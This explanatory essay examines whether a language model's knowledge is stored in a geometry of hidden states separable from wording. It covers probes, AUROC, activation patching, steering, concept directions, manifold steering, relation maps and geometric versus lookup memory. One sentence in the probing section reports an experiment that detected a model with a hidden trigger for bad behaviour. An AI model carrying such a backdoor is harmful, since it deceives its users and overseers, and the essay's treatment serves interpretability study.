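# Is a language model's knowledge stored in a geometry separable from wording, and what would a "truth space" have to contain?

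## The hypothesis and the four claims it combines

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. As it runs, it turns each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with very many dimensions. A recurring hypothesis is that a model's knowledge consists in how these points lie relative to one another. On this view, positions and directions encode concepts and their relations, and language only expresses what the arrangement already contains. *The Latent Space* (2026) similarly distinguishes a "verbal space" of words from a latent space of internal vectors. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) models the internal vectors as points on a smooth curved surface and describes natural language as "only a coarse quantization" of it, roughly as a rounded number approximates an exact one.

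Three sentences help to make the idea concrete:

- Paris is the capital of France.
- Paris est la capitale de la France.
- Paris is the capital of Italy.

The English sentence about France and its French translation share their content, which is the meaning a text has in common with its paraphrases and translations. The two English sentences share nearly all of their surface form, which is everything about a text that can change while its meaning stays the same, including language, word order, spelling and phrasing. In a space of knowledge, the translations should presumably lie closer together than the two English sentences, because the translations state the same fact and the sentence about Italy is false. A space organised by wording would instead place the two English sentences close together.

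Measurements on real models show that wording considerably affects a sentence's vector. *Steering beyond Language* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) computed one vector per sentence for 1,500 groups of parallel sentences across 18 languages, using LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta. It compared each sentence with its translation and with an unrelated sentence in its own language. The unrelated sentence was closer in 36.2% of comparisons. On average, the translation was 85.6% as far away as the unrelated sentence, so sharing a meaning reduced the distance surprisingly little. This was a fairly easy test, because the unrelated sentences did not copy the original's wording as the sentence about Italy does.

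Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, ran the harder version of the test within English. They used triplets of a sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor with similar wording but a different meaning. One triplet has "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", a paraphrase in which the building contains the parked motorcycle, and a distractor that changes only "inside" to "outside". A model passes if its representations of the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Shared wording caused errors at every depth of the models, though less often in the later layers. Models trained to compare meanings were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person, but struggled when it changed only a colour or a spatial relation.

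However, whether two points in these spaces are close depends on how distance is measured. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that there is no special reason to use the ordinary measure of angles and lengths, and derive a different one that respects the structure of language. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026), a preprint, tested sentence pairs matched for shared words. Sameness of meaning showed up well when a model processed both sentences together, but less well when a classifier had only two separately computed vectors to compare. If that result holds up, the model computes afterwards some of what appears to be stored in the vectors' positions.

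### What persists and what the model computes

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a starting vector for each token in a table, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors one layer at a time. A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step as

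h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where ℓ numbers the layer and h′_ℓ is the vector after attention has made its addition. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer; many papers call it an activation. After the last layer, a final computation turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

A sentence therefore has many positions, one for the hidden state of every token at every layer. In a model that processes text from left to right, the hidden state at "Paris" cannot depend on the word "France" if "France" comes later in the sentence. Researchers who want one point per sentence usually take the last token's hidden state or average over all the tokens. Rizwan and colleagues found that averages generally kept paraphrases together better than last tokens did.

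Training sets a model's weights, which are the entries of the token table and of the matrices inside attention and the MLPs. The weights are the same for every input and remain on disk when nobody is using the model, whereas hidden states are specific to one input and exist only while the model processes it.

This is a problem for the hypothesis as usually stated, because it is about hidden states, while what the model stores between runs is weights. An idle model contains no point for "Paris is the capital of France". The weights encode a procedure that produces such a point when the model processes the sentence, so the hypothesis can mean at most that this procedure reliably arranges its results to mirror what the model has learned. The token table is a partial exception, since it is both stored and geometric, but it has vectors for tokens such as "Paris" and "capital", not for the proposition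 (a claim that can be true or false) that Paris is the capital of France. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that associations of this sort are stored in the MLP weights.

### How researchers read and change hidden states

Researchers either read hidden states, which can show that information is present, or interfere with them, which can show that the model uses it. Many overstatements about what models "know" come from treating evidence of presence as evidence of use.

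The standard tool for reading a property from hidden states is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict that property. A linear probe computes a score w·h + b, where h is the hidden state and w and b are learned from labelled examples. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a probe that predicts from a hidden layer whether the input was English or French. If the probe works on new inputs, the hidden states contain information about the language. Failure shows very little, because the information may be there in a form that this probe is too simple to detect. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports that researchers have often concluded from such failures that the information is absent.

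A probe that succeeds at detecting truth may have learned something that merely accompanies truth in the training examples. Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues, in *Truth as a Trajectory*, argue that linear probes aimed at reasoning learn surface word patterns. A sufficiently flexible probe can also fit noise. One check is to assign random labels to the same inputs, retrain the probe, and subtract its accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real task. If the difference is small, the original accuracy came mostly from the probe's flexibility. Even if a probe avoids both problems, later layers may not use the information it found. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as settled in the literature that information can be available in a model without being causally used.

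Many papers report probe results as AUROC (some write AUC), the chance that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly inverted one gives 0. Because AUROC depends only on order, it can hide the failure that matters for the Paris sentences. Suppose a probe gives a true English sentence 0.9 and a false one 0.6, and a true French sentence 0.5 and a false one 0.2. Within each language the AUROC is 1. When the languages are pooled, the false English sentence outscores the true French one, so one of the four true–false pairs is in the wrong order and the AUROC drops to 0.75. A high AUROC also doesn't show what the probe has detected. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in which a direction built from generic yes-and-no answers about doing something dangerous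 detected the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. The experimenters' explanation was that the two groups of hidden states lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

In activation patching, a researcher replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with one from another run and observes how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its hidden states. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one hidden state with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that hidden state was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.

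What a patch tests depends on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that patching into the Colosseum prompt from "The Louvre is in" isolates the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the same sentence isolates the language. This makes the method well suited to separating content from surface form. If patching in a hidden state restores the right answer in a run with altered input, that state was sufficient for the answer. If replacing the state in a normal run breaks the right answer, it was necessary. Neither result implies the other. Some models also have backup components that take over when a researcher disables the main one, which makes the main one look less important than it is. Such findings hold only for the prompts tested, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023)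 found, in models of up to six billion weights, that they can also change with the metric and the way of altering the input.

Steering changes a model's output by adding a vector to a hidden state h. The new state is h + αv, where α sets the strength and v is often the average hidden state for one kind of text minus the average for another, for example true statements minus similar false ones. If the output changes as predicted, v influences the behaviour, but this does not show that the model ordinarily relies on v. Adding v may disturb several features at once or affect the output through a route that normal processing never uses. Barez and colleagues add that a vector that works on one task or model often fails on another.

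Steering can also fail because it follows a straight line where the geometry is curved. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a small network trained to predict images of a car in a valley. The car's positions lay along a curve in the network's internal space. Moving a vector along this curve moved the car smoothly over the hill, but moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled images and sometimes made the car jump to another place.

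### The four claims

With these tools in view, the hypothesis comes apart into four claims. The separation hypothesis is their conjunction.

1. Geometry encodes what concepts are and how they relate. Positions, distances and directions among hidden states correspond to concepts and their relations, whether along straight lines, as the linear representation hypothesis has it, or along curves.
2. That geometry is independent of surface form. The same content gets the same place, or the same relations to other places, whatever language or phrasing it arrives in.
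3. The geometry encodes truth as well as relatedness. Something about where "Paris is the capital of Italy" lands marks it as false.
4. Someone could extract the geometry, store it, and give it a new language interface.

Each of the four claims can be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence. People tend to move from the first claim to the fourth as if evidence for one supported them all.

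A geometry can be orderly and still be entirely about wording. Goodfire found a set of hidden states in which words are ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", with "door" at one end, "car" further along and "wire" at the far end. This satisfies the first claim, because position encodes a relation between words, but the relation is one of sound, which translation doesn't preserve. A model could also have an accurate map of countries and capitals for English and a separate, unconnected one for French, which only the second claim rules out.

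A geometry can also be the same in every language without representing whether a statement is true. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue that word statistics are enough to explain why the months form a circle inside language models and why a linear probe can recover the latitude and longitude of cities. How often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them, and they prove for simpler word-vector models that this regularity produces the circle. The circle persists even after they remove every sentence in which two months occur together. They were not testing truth, so the result does not count against a truth code elsewhere in the model, but it does show how much structure can arise from which words occur together. "Paris", "capital" and "Italy" often do. The English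 sentence saying that Paris is the capital of Italy and its French translation could be represented by the same point, which would fully satisfy the second claim, without anything about that point marking the proposition as false.

Suppose that the hidden states do mark it. In the usual experiments, the evidence would be a truth direction, one that separates true from false statements on a given dataset, model and layer. The direction is a list of numbers and easy to save, but without the model there are no hidden states to apply it to. One could also save the hidden states of a million sentences, but there would still be no way to place a new sentence among them. Saving the weights as well would solve this, but that means keeping the whole model, so the knowledge has not been extracted. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) takes the philosophical position that a model's knowledge is "constituted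 through movement rather than storage". This is an interpretation and not an experimental finding, but if it is right, the fourth claim fails even if the other three are true.

A later claim can also hold when an earlier one fails. For example, a truth direction that worked only in English would satisfy the third claim but violate the second.

### The term "truth space"

"Truth space" is not an established technical term. The closest term in the research literature is "truth subspace", which *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses for a low-dimensional part of the space of hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the false statements that models produce, uses the phrase "the space of truth" more loosely and discusses what regions it might have. For the separation hypothesis, a truth space is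 a stored geometry from which the truth of propositions could be read without the original model's language.

This asks for much more than a truth subspace does. A truth subspace sorts statements that are already in words and that the model has already processed. A truth space would have to sort without that processing, and its sorting would have to match the facts. A truth subspace may not meet the second condition. In the simplified setting that *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* analyses, the "true" attribute of a subject is the one the training text most often gives it. If most of that text said that Paris was the capital of Italy, a sentence saying so would count as true.

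## How positions and directions can encode concepts and relations

The linear representation hypothesis, the most developed version of the first claim, holds that a model represents a high-level concept as a direction in the space of its hidden states. Some researchers mean that the differences between paired words, such as "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king", all point the same way. Others mean that a linear probe can detect the concept, and still others that adding a vector changes the concept and nothing else. Park and colleagues formalized the hypothesis in a way that connects these three ideas.

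### Concepts as directions

In their version, a concept is anything about a text that can change while the rest stays the same. They specify a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in that respect. The concept male⇒female has pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen", and English⇒French has pairs such as "king" and "roi". Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary regardless of the other's value. Sex and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. Language is therefore also a concept with its own direction, so this geometry contains surface form as well as content.

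The definitions apply to the last step of a language model, where it turns a hidden state into probabilities. The model has a context vector λ(x), which is the final hidden state for the text x so far, and a word vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. It computes

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

On the output side, a concept W has a direction γ_W if the difference between the word vectors of every counterfactual pair is a positive multiple of γ_W. "Queen" minus "king" must therefore point in the same direction as "woman" minus "man", though it may be longer or shorter. This makes γ_W usable as a probe, because the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), which equals α λ(x) · γ_W for some positive number α and is linear in the context vector λ(x). Unlike a probe trained on labelled text, γ_W picks up no accidental correlations, such as most of the French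 examples being about men.

On the input side, pairs of contexts replace pairs of words. "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," should differ only in whether the next word is masculine or feminine. A concept has an input-side direction λ_W if, for every such pair, the difference between the two context vectors is a positive multiple of λ_W. Park and colleagues prove that adding λ_W to a context vector raises the odds of "queen" against "king" but doesn't change the odds of "King" against "king", because capitalisation is causally separable from sex.

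"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in the seven-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2. For every concept except thing⇒part, the differences between paired words lined up with a direction estimated from the concept's other pairs, and much more closely than the differences between random pairs did. Adding a concept's direction to the model's internal representation also changed its output as predicted. After "Long live the", the most likely next word was "king". Adding a small amount of the male⇒female direction made it "Queen", and adding four times as much removed "king" from the five most likely words.

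This is good evidence for a fairly narrow claim. The experiments cover the final layer, not the intermediate layers where most of the processing happens. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method needs two-valued concepts and pairs of single-token words. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that some features have no natural counterfactual, such as one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

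### Why angles depend on a choice

Angles and lengths depend on an inner product, a rule for combining two vectors into a number. The usual rule multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, but training gives no reason to prefer it. Suppose that, in two dimensions, male⇒female is the direction (1, 0) and English⇒French is the perpendicular direction (0, 1). If we replace every word vector (a, b) with (a + b, b) and every context vector (c, d) with (c, d − c), the product of a word vector and a context vector is still ac + bd, so the model makes the same predictions. But the two concept directions are now (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart.

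Park and colleagues therefore choose a rule under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular, and call it a causal inner product. Finding it directly would require the directions of a very large number of concepts. Instead, they assume that if someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads them to

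⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The rule gives less weight to directions in which word vectors vary a lot anyway. It isn't the only rule that fits their requirements, and they have no principle for picking a unique one. Its main advantage is that it converts a concept's output-side direction into its input-side direction, so the same word pairs supply both a probe and a steering vector.

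*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations they count as the same. Anyone who stored a geometry would therefore also have to store the rule for measuring it.

### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts have no opposite. No word is to "animal" as "queen" is to "king". In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), the same group and Yibo Jiang represent a feature such as "is an animal" as a vector with a definite length, not just a direction between two alternatives. A category with several members is then a shape, which a poster for the paper defines as the convex hull of the members' vectors. This is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all.

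If the members can vary freely enough, this shape is a simplex: a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four, and so on in higher dimensions. To see why, suppose the word vector for "bird" lay halfway between those for "mammal" and "fish". Its score in any context would be the average of the other two, so a context that made "mammal" and "fish" equally likely would have to make "bird" just as likely. A model that needs to express "a mammal or a fish, but not a bird" therefore can't put the three on a line.

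For concepts in a hierarchy, the paper predicts that the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and that the difference between "dog" and "mammal" should be perpendicular to both. Moving from "mammal" to "bird" would then not change the part of the vector that represents "animal". The paper reports support for these predictions in Gemma and LLaMA-3, two families of open models, using more than 900 concepts from the word hierarchy in WordNet, a lexical database.

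However, it's unclear how much this support is worth. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that the right angles and the polytopes appear practically everywhere, including where there is no hierarchy or category to explain them. High-dimensional spaces produce both almost for free. In 2,048 dimensions the cosine of the angle between two random vectors is typically within a few hundredths of zero, so they are nearly perpendicular, and any four random points form a tetrahedron of some kind. A convincing test has to show that real hierarchies have more of this structure than arbitrary groups of words. Slides for the paper include a comparison with shuffled vectors, which is a step in that direction. (The structure may also have a simple origin, since *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*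 (2026) attributes it to which words appear together.)

### Circles and curves

The days of the week fit on a circle but not on a straight line, which would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends although they are neighbours. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) credits earlier work by Engels and colleagues and by Modell and colleagues with finding such a circle in hidden states. According to *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), Engels and colleagues also replaced the angle for one day with the angle for another, which changed the model's predictions about days.

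Arranging the days of the week in a circle would make calendar arithmetic easy, since adding three days would be three-sevenths of a turn. Models don't necessarily calculate this way, though. Feucht and colleagues, whom Appapogu and colleagues cite, conclude that Llama uses standard addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared the geometry of Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states with the model's behaviour by asking it questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the hidden states at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer, which gave one point per day, and fitted a smooth curve (a simple example of a manifold) through the points. They then did the same with the model's output probabilities. The outputs also form a loop, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to its neighbours.

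If the hidden-state curve is the right description, distances along it should match distances along the output curve better than straight-line distances do. They did, for days and for three other tasks:

| Task | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 0.999 | 0.71 |
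| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The straight-line distance between the model's representations of two ages poorly predicted how differently the model behaved. This is surprising because age has an obvious order and no cycle, so a single direction might seem enough to encode it.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied how a model represents quantities it has to work out from the prompt. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the hidden states followed a curve. Varying the standard deviation produced another curve. Varying both produced a surface that was not simply the sum of the two curves, so the model doesn't represent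 the mean and standard deviation separately.

Linear probes still worked on these curved data, identifying which of nine means had generated the numbers with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe that could tell 300 from 350 became less useful on means further from that range. Short stretches of the curve are nearly straight, so a linear probe works on them, but no single direction represents "larger mean" along the whole curve. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a concept is encoded as one direction.

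### Steering along the curve

Straight-line steering, which garbled the images of Goodfire's car, also fails on a circle, because the line between two points passes through the interior, where natural hidden states don't occur. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is nearly four-fifths of the way from the circle to its centre, which is equally far from every day.

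Wurgaft and colleagues compared two ways of getting from one value to another. Linear steering uses the points

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

as t goes from 0 to 1. Manifold steering applies the same formula to positions along the fitted curve, and converts each result back into a hidden state. It therefore passes through Tuesday and Wednesday on the way from Monday to Thursday. They took 50 points along each path, inserted each into the model in place of its own hidden state, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts.

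Manifold steering moved probability smoothly from each day to the next. Linear steering made it jump between days that aren't adjacent, which the researchers call "teleportation". Around the middle of the path, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single day. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, also describes the tokens predicted there as not being days of the week. The researchers then ran the comparison in reverse, searching for hidden states that would produce the natural sequence of outputs. They didn't use the fitted curve in this search, but the path they found still followed it. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because it links the curve's shape to the model's behavior.

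Sarfati and colleagues found a subtler failure with their number lists. They moved hidden states in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for 700. When the predicted mean reached 500, the predictions were spread much too widely. Moving along the curve shifted the mean and kept the spread close to 100. The steering was supposed to change only the mean, so the extra spread was a failure, though a wide spread isn't always nonsense. When the numbers in a prompt switched from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the model's predictions also widened, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

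### How much of a concept the methods recover

The two steering studies share some authors, and both use quantities with a natural order. Appapogu and colleagues, at Boston University and the Technion, covered a wider range, testing six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years), ten methods and four models with 1 billion to 27 billion weights.

Their benchmark tests a recovered geometry by using it to generate text. They collect hidden states from just before a concept word, as in "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is", and fit a shape to them. Then they draw random points from the shape, mix each point s into the hidden state h of an unrelated prompt by replacing h with (1 − α)h + αs, and let the model generate text. A second language model judges whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and still follows the original instruction. It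 also lists the members of the concept that appear, so a shape for animals that produced only dogs would score badly. The overall score combines these measures and runs from 0 to 2.

On the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, the two methods that look for a single direction scored 1.04 and 0.68. Five methods that fit a flat subspace around the concept's average hidden state scored between 1.54 and 1.59, so a category such as animals evidently spans more than one direction. A control that sampled in all directions around the average, without fitting a shape, scored 1.39, which suggests that much of the success came from finding the right region. The control did substantially worse on the other three models, so the shape mattered more there.

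The researchers also tested the curves of Wurgaft and colleagues on the days of the week. On Gemma-3-27B, the curve scored 1.93, the best of any method. On Llama-3.1-8B it scored 1.71, behind a flat subspace at 1.81, even though Wurgaft and colleagues had measured the circle in that model. When some of the days were left out of the fit, the curve's score fell to 1.84 on Gemma and 1.69 on Llama. The method requires ordered values, so it doesn't yet apply to animals or countries. No method consistently beat a prompt that asked the model to bring up the concept.

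One test of whether a geometry stores knowledge is whether fitting it to some members of a category makes it cover others. Appapogu and colleagues withheld individual members of categories such as animals and countries from the fitting data, and sometimes a whole group such as mammals, then counted mentions of members absent from that data in the steered text. For Gemma-3-1B, steering with a flat subspace found by factor analysis (a standard way of finding a few shared causes of variation) produced on average 72 mentions of unseen animals, 26 of unseen countries and 76 of unseen vehicles. One of the single-direction methods produced 6, 4 and 4. These are counts over many generated texts, not percentages of each category.

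The animals that weren't in the data show that the fitted region represents animals in general, but not that it contains those particular animals. The rest of the model was still running, so moving the hidden state to a position that means "animal" may be enough for the later layers to produce a specific one. The researchers also tested only one layer per model and used a language model as the judge, and its judgments don't always match people's.

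### Relations as offsets

A map of concepts is not yet a body of knowledge. Knowing that Paris is a city and France a country doesn't settle which is the capital of which, so the geometry also has to encode relations. The simplest proposal is that each relation is an offset, a fixed vector r such that

x + r = y

for every pair x and y in the relation. For capitals, France + r = Paris and Japan + r = Tokyo. This can work exactly, because each country has one capital and each capital belongs to one country. (The few exceptions don't matter here.)

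Adding a fixed offset r cannot represent some other relations. Marriage is symmetric, so if x + r = y, then y + r = x. Substituting one equation into the other gives 2r = 0, so r = 0 and x = y, which would put both spouses in every couple at the same point. "Contains the city" relates France to both Paris and Lyon. Since France + r is only one point, Paris and Lyon would have to coincide. The reverse relation, from cities to their country, has the same problem, because adding the same offset to two cities gives the same country only if the cities are at the same point.

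"Is located in" also fails, because it is transitive. Lyon is in France, France is in Europe, and Lyon is in Europe. The first two facts place Europe at Lyon + 2r and the third places it at Lyon + r, so r must again be zero.

These results apply less strictly to a language model, because it only needs approximate answers. Paris and Lyon could be different points that both lie near France + r. But the offset alone would then not distinguish French cities from others that happen to be near the same point. Park and colleagues found a direction for every concept they tested except thing⇒part, which is also one-to-many because most things have several parts. That exception is consistent with the algebra, but a single case is weak evidence.

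### Relations as maps

A more flexible proposal is an affine map, y = Wx + b, where W is a matrix that can rotate, stretch or flatten the space and b is an offset. The offset model is the special case in which W leaves every vector unchanged. Other choices of W solve most of that model's problems. For marriage, W can reverse every vector, so that y = b − x. Then x = b − y as well, so the spouses can be mirror images instead of the same point. For cities and their country, W can flatten the directions in which Paris and Lyon differ, so that both map to France.

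One-to-many relations remain a problem, because Wx + b is still one point. In a language model, though, that point can be a hidden state from which the final step assigns a reasonable probability to several cities, rather than the vector of one city.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether models really behave like this. Take "Miles Davis plays the", which a model completes with "trumpet". The researchers read the hidden state s of "Miles Davis" at an intermediate layer and the final hidden state o from which the model predicts "trumpet". Between the two lie many layers of complicated processing, which they call F. Near a particular subject s₀, calculus gives the approximation

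F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b

where W is the matrix of derivatives of F, which records how much each number in the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. They averaged W and b over eight examples of a relation and scaled W up by a constant, because the raw estimate was too weak. Then they applied the map to new subjects and checked whether it predicted the same next token as the full model. (As *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) notes, the bias b and the scaling distinguish this from Geoffrey Hinton's linear version of 1986.)

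The researchers tested 47 relations, covering facts, common sense, linguistic knowledge and stereotypes. For 48% of them, the map reproduced the model's answers for more than half of the subjects. Most of these results are for GPT-J, an older open model, and only for cases that it answered correctly. An offset alone did clearly worse, as did the same affine map applied to the subject's starting vector from the token table. This means the early layers first have to add information about a subject, such as Miles Davis, to the vector.

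The maps also worked in reverse. Inverting W gives the change to the model's representation of "Miles Davis" that should make it answer "guitar". For almost all relations, such edits succeeded more often than the maps' predictions did.

Linear methods failed on some relations. None reproduced more than 6% of GPT-J's answers about which person runs which company, although the model correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. The methods did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for a linear code at one layer. Whatever the reason, GPT-J could produce these facts without having them in a form that one affine map could read.

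In another experiment, the researchers stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts, the model's first choice was the true answer only 2% of the time. When they applied the relation's map to the hidden state of the subject, here "England", the true answer came first 54% of the time. So the information a model has available about an entity can differ from what it writes, and applying the relation's map shows the difference.

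It's less certain that each map captures exactly one relation. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied the map for each relation to the subjects of all the others. Some maps gave the correct answer to more than 70% of another relation's questions. The map from a capital to its country and the map from a dish to its country both extracted something like "the country associated with this". A map for the first letter of a word also worked for superlatives, since many begin with the same token as the plain adjective.

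This redundancy allowed Christ and colleagues to compress the whole collection. The 47 separate matrices contain about 788 million numbers, but a shared structure with under one million did better on the same relations. On new subjects from a larger set of 79 relations, the compressed maps were right 42% of the time, a modest improvement on the 30% achieved by always guessing the most common answer. Reading truth from such maps is a problem, because a map that finds the country associated with a place would presumably return France for both Lyon and Paris, and so couldn't reject "Lyon is the capital of France".

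Even where an affine map works well, the points alone don't determine it. In GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional space, a few hundred points will normally be independent enough that, for any set of targets, some affine map sends the points to them. The same points allow one map that sends France to Paris and Italy to Rome, and another that swaps the two capitals. The maps of Hernandez and colleagues are meaningful because eight examples were enough to predict the answers for new subjects, using information from the model's own layers.

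A file containing only the vectors for France, Paris, Italy and Rome would leave out the map from each country to its capital, whether the model stores facts as positions or looks them up. A pure offset would be an exception, since someone looking only at the points could notice the same difference between each country and its capital. But offsets did worse than full maps, and the algebra rules them out for many relations.

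## Whether facts are stored as positions or looked up

A model's weights can hold the same facts in two ways. In an associative memory, the vectors for the entities are arbitrary, and a separate matrix acts as a lookup table of which entities go together. In a geometric memory, the vectors themselves hold the facts, because training has moved related entities close together. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, draw this contrast and argue that models trained on simple networks of facts tend to use geometric memory. Most earlier research on real language models suggests that they use lookup. Saving only the vectors would preserve the facts in a geometric memory but none of those in an associative one, so the fourth claim depends heavily on which kind a model uses.

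### One path, two memories

Suppose a model has to store the links of a short path, A–B–C–D. The training data mentions A with B, B with C, and C with D, and nothing else.

An associative memory gives every entity u a vector Φ(u). In the simplest case, all these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The memory scores a pair by

Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

where W is the sum of Φ(x)Φ(y)ᵀ over all linked pairs x and y. Multiplying W by Φ(A) on the left removes every term except the one that starts with A, because Φ(A) is perpendicular to the other vectors. Multiplying the result by Φ(B) gives 1, and multiplying it by Φ(C) or Φ(D) gives 0. Retrieval is exact, but the table doesn't show that C is nearer to A than D is. To find that out, the model would have to look up one link after another.

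A geometric memory has no W and scores a pair by

Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v)

so the positions have to contain everything. Noroozizadeh and colleagues connect these positions with the leading eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which entities are linked. For this path, the most informative eigenvector places the entities on a line, keeping linked ones as close together as it can without putting them all at the same point. A gets the position 0.65, B 0.27, C −0.27 and D −0.65. In one dimension, the score is just the product of two positions:

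| Pair | Steps apart | Lookup score | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| B–C | 1 | 1 | −0.07 |
| C–D | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| A–C | 2 | 0 | −0.18 |
| B–D | 2 | 0 | −0.18 |
| A–D | 3 | 0 | −0.43 |

The position scores rank pairs correctly by nearness, including pairs that never occurred together in the data. But the true link B–C has a negative score, closer to the scores of the false links A–C and B–D than to those of the other two true links. B also scores higher with itself (0.07) than with C. Noroozizadeh and colleagues report that real networks usually suppress such self-matches by other means, but still describe retrieval from a geometric memory as approximate.

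Another difference is that a lookup table can contain the link from A to B without the link from B to A. When facts are stored as positions, both links have the same strength, because Φ(A)ᵀΦ(B) always equals Φ(B)ᵀΦ(A).

### The path-star experiment

Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a "path-star" graph to find out which kind of memory a model learns. In this graph, thousands of separate paths of equal length lead out from a central node. Each path ends in a leaf, and the node names are arbitrary tokens. Some training examples gave the model a node and asked for a neighbour, and these covered every link in the graph. Others gave it a leaf and asked for the whole path from the centre, but these covered only some of the leaves. The researchers then tested the model on paths to the remaining leaves. It had seen the links in these paths only in separate examples.

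The first step is the hardest because the model must choose among as many as 10,000 paths, which means working back from the leaf to the centre before writing anything. After that, each node has only one continuation. In the strictest version of the experiment, the researchers trained the model on the first step alone, so it got no help from the rest of the path. On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, with 75% of the paths in the training data, the models predicted the first step for unseen leaves with up to 100% accuracy. With 10,000 paths, guessing would be right 0.01% of the time. This worked for both a transformer and Mamba, an architecture without attention.

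This task should be very hard to learn with a lookup table, because the model would need one lookup for each step of the path, each starting from the result of the last. The number of possible chains of lookups grows exponentially with their length, and all the wrong ones do about equally badly, so training gives no indication of which are closer to the right one. The researchers froze the token vectors at their random starting values, which stopped training from arranging them. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model still hadn't learned the task. They call this preliminary evidence, since a different training setup might have succeeded.

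When the vectors were free to move, the leaf and the first node of each path ended up closer to each other than to the nodes of other paths. The model can then find the first step just by picking the neighbour of the centre whose vector best matches the leaf's.

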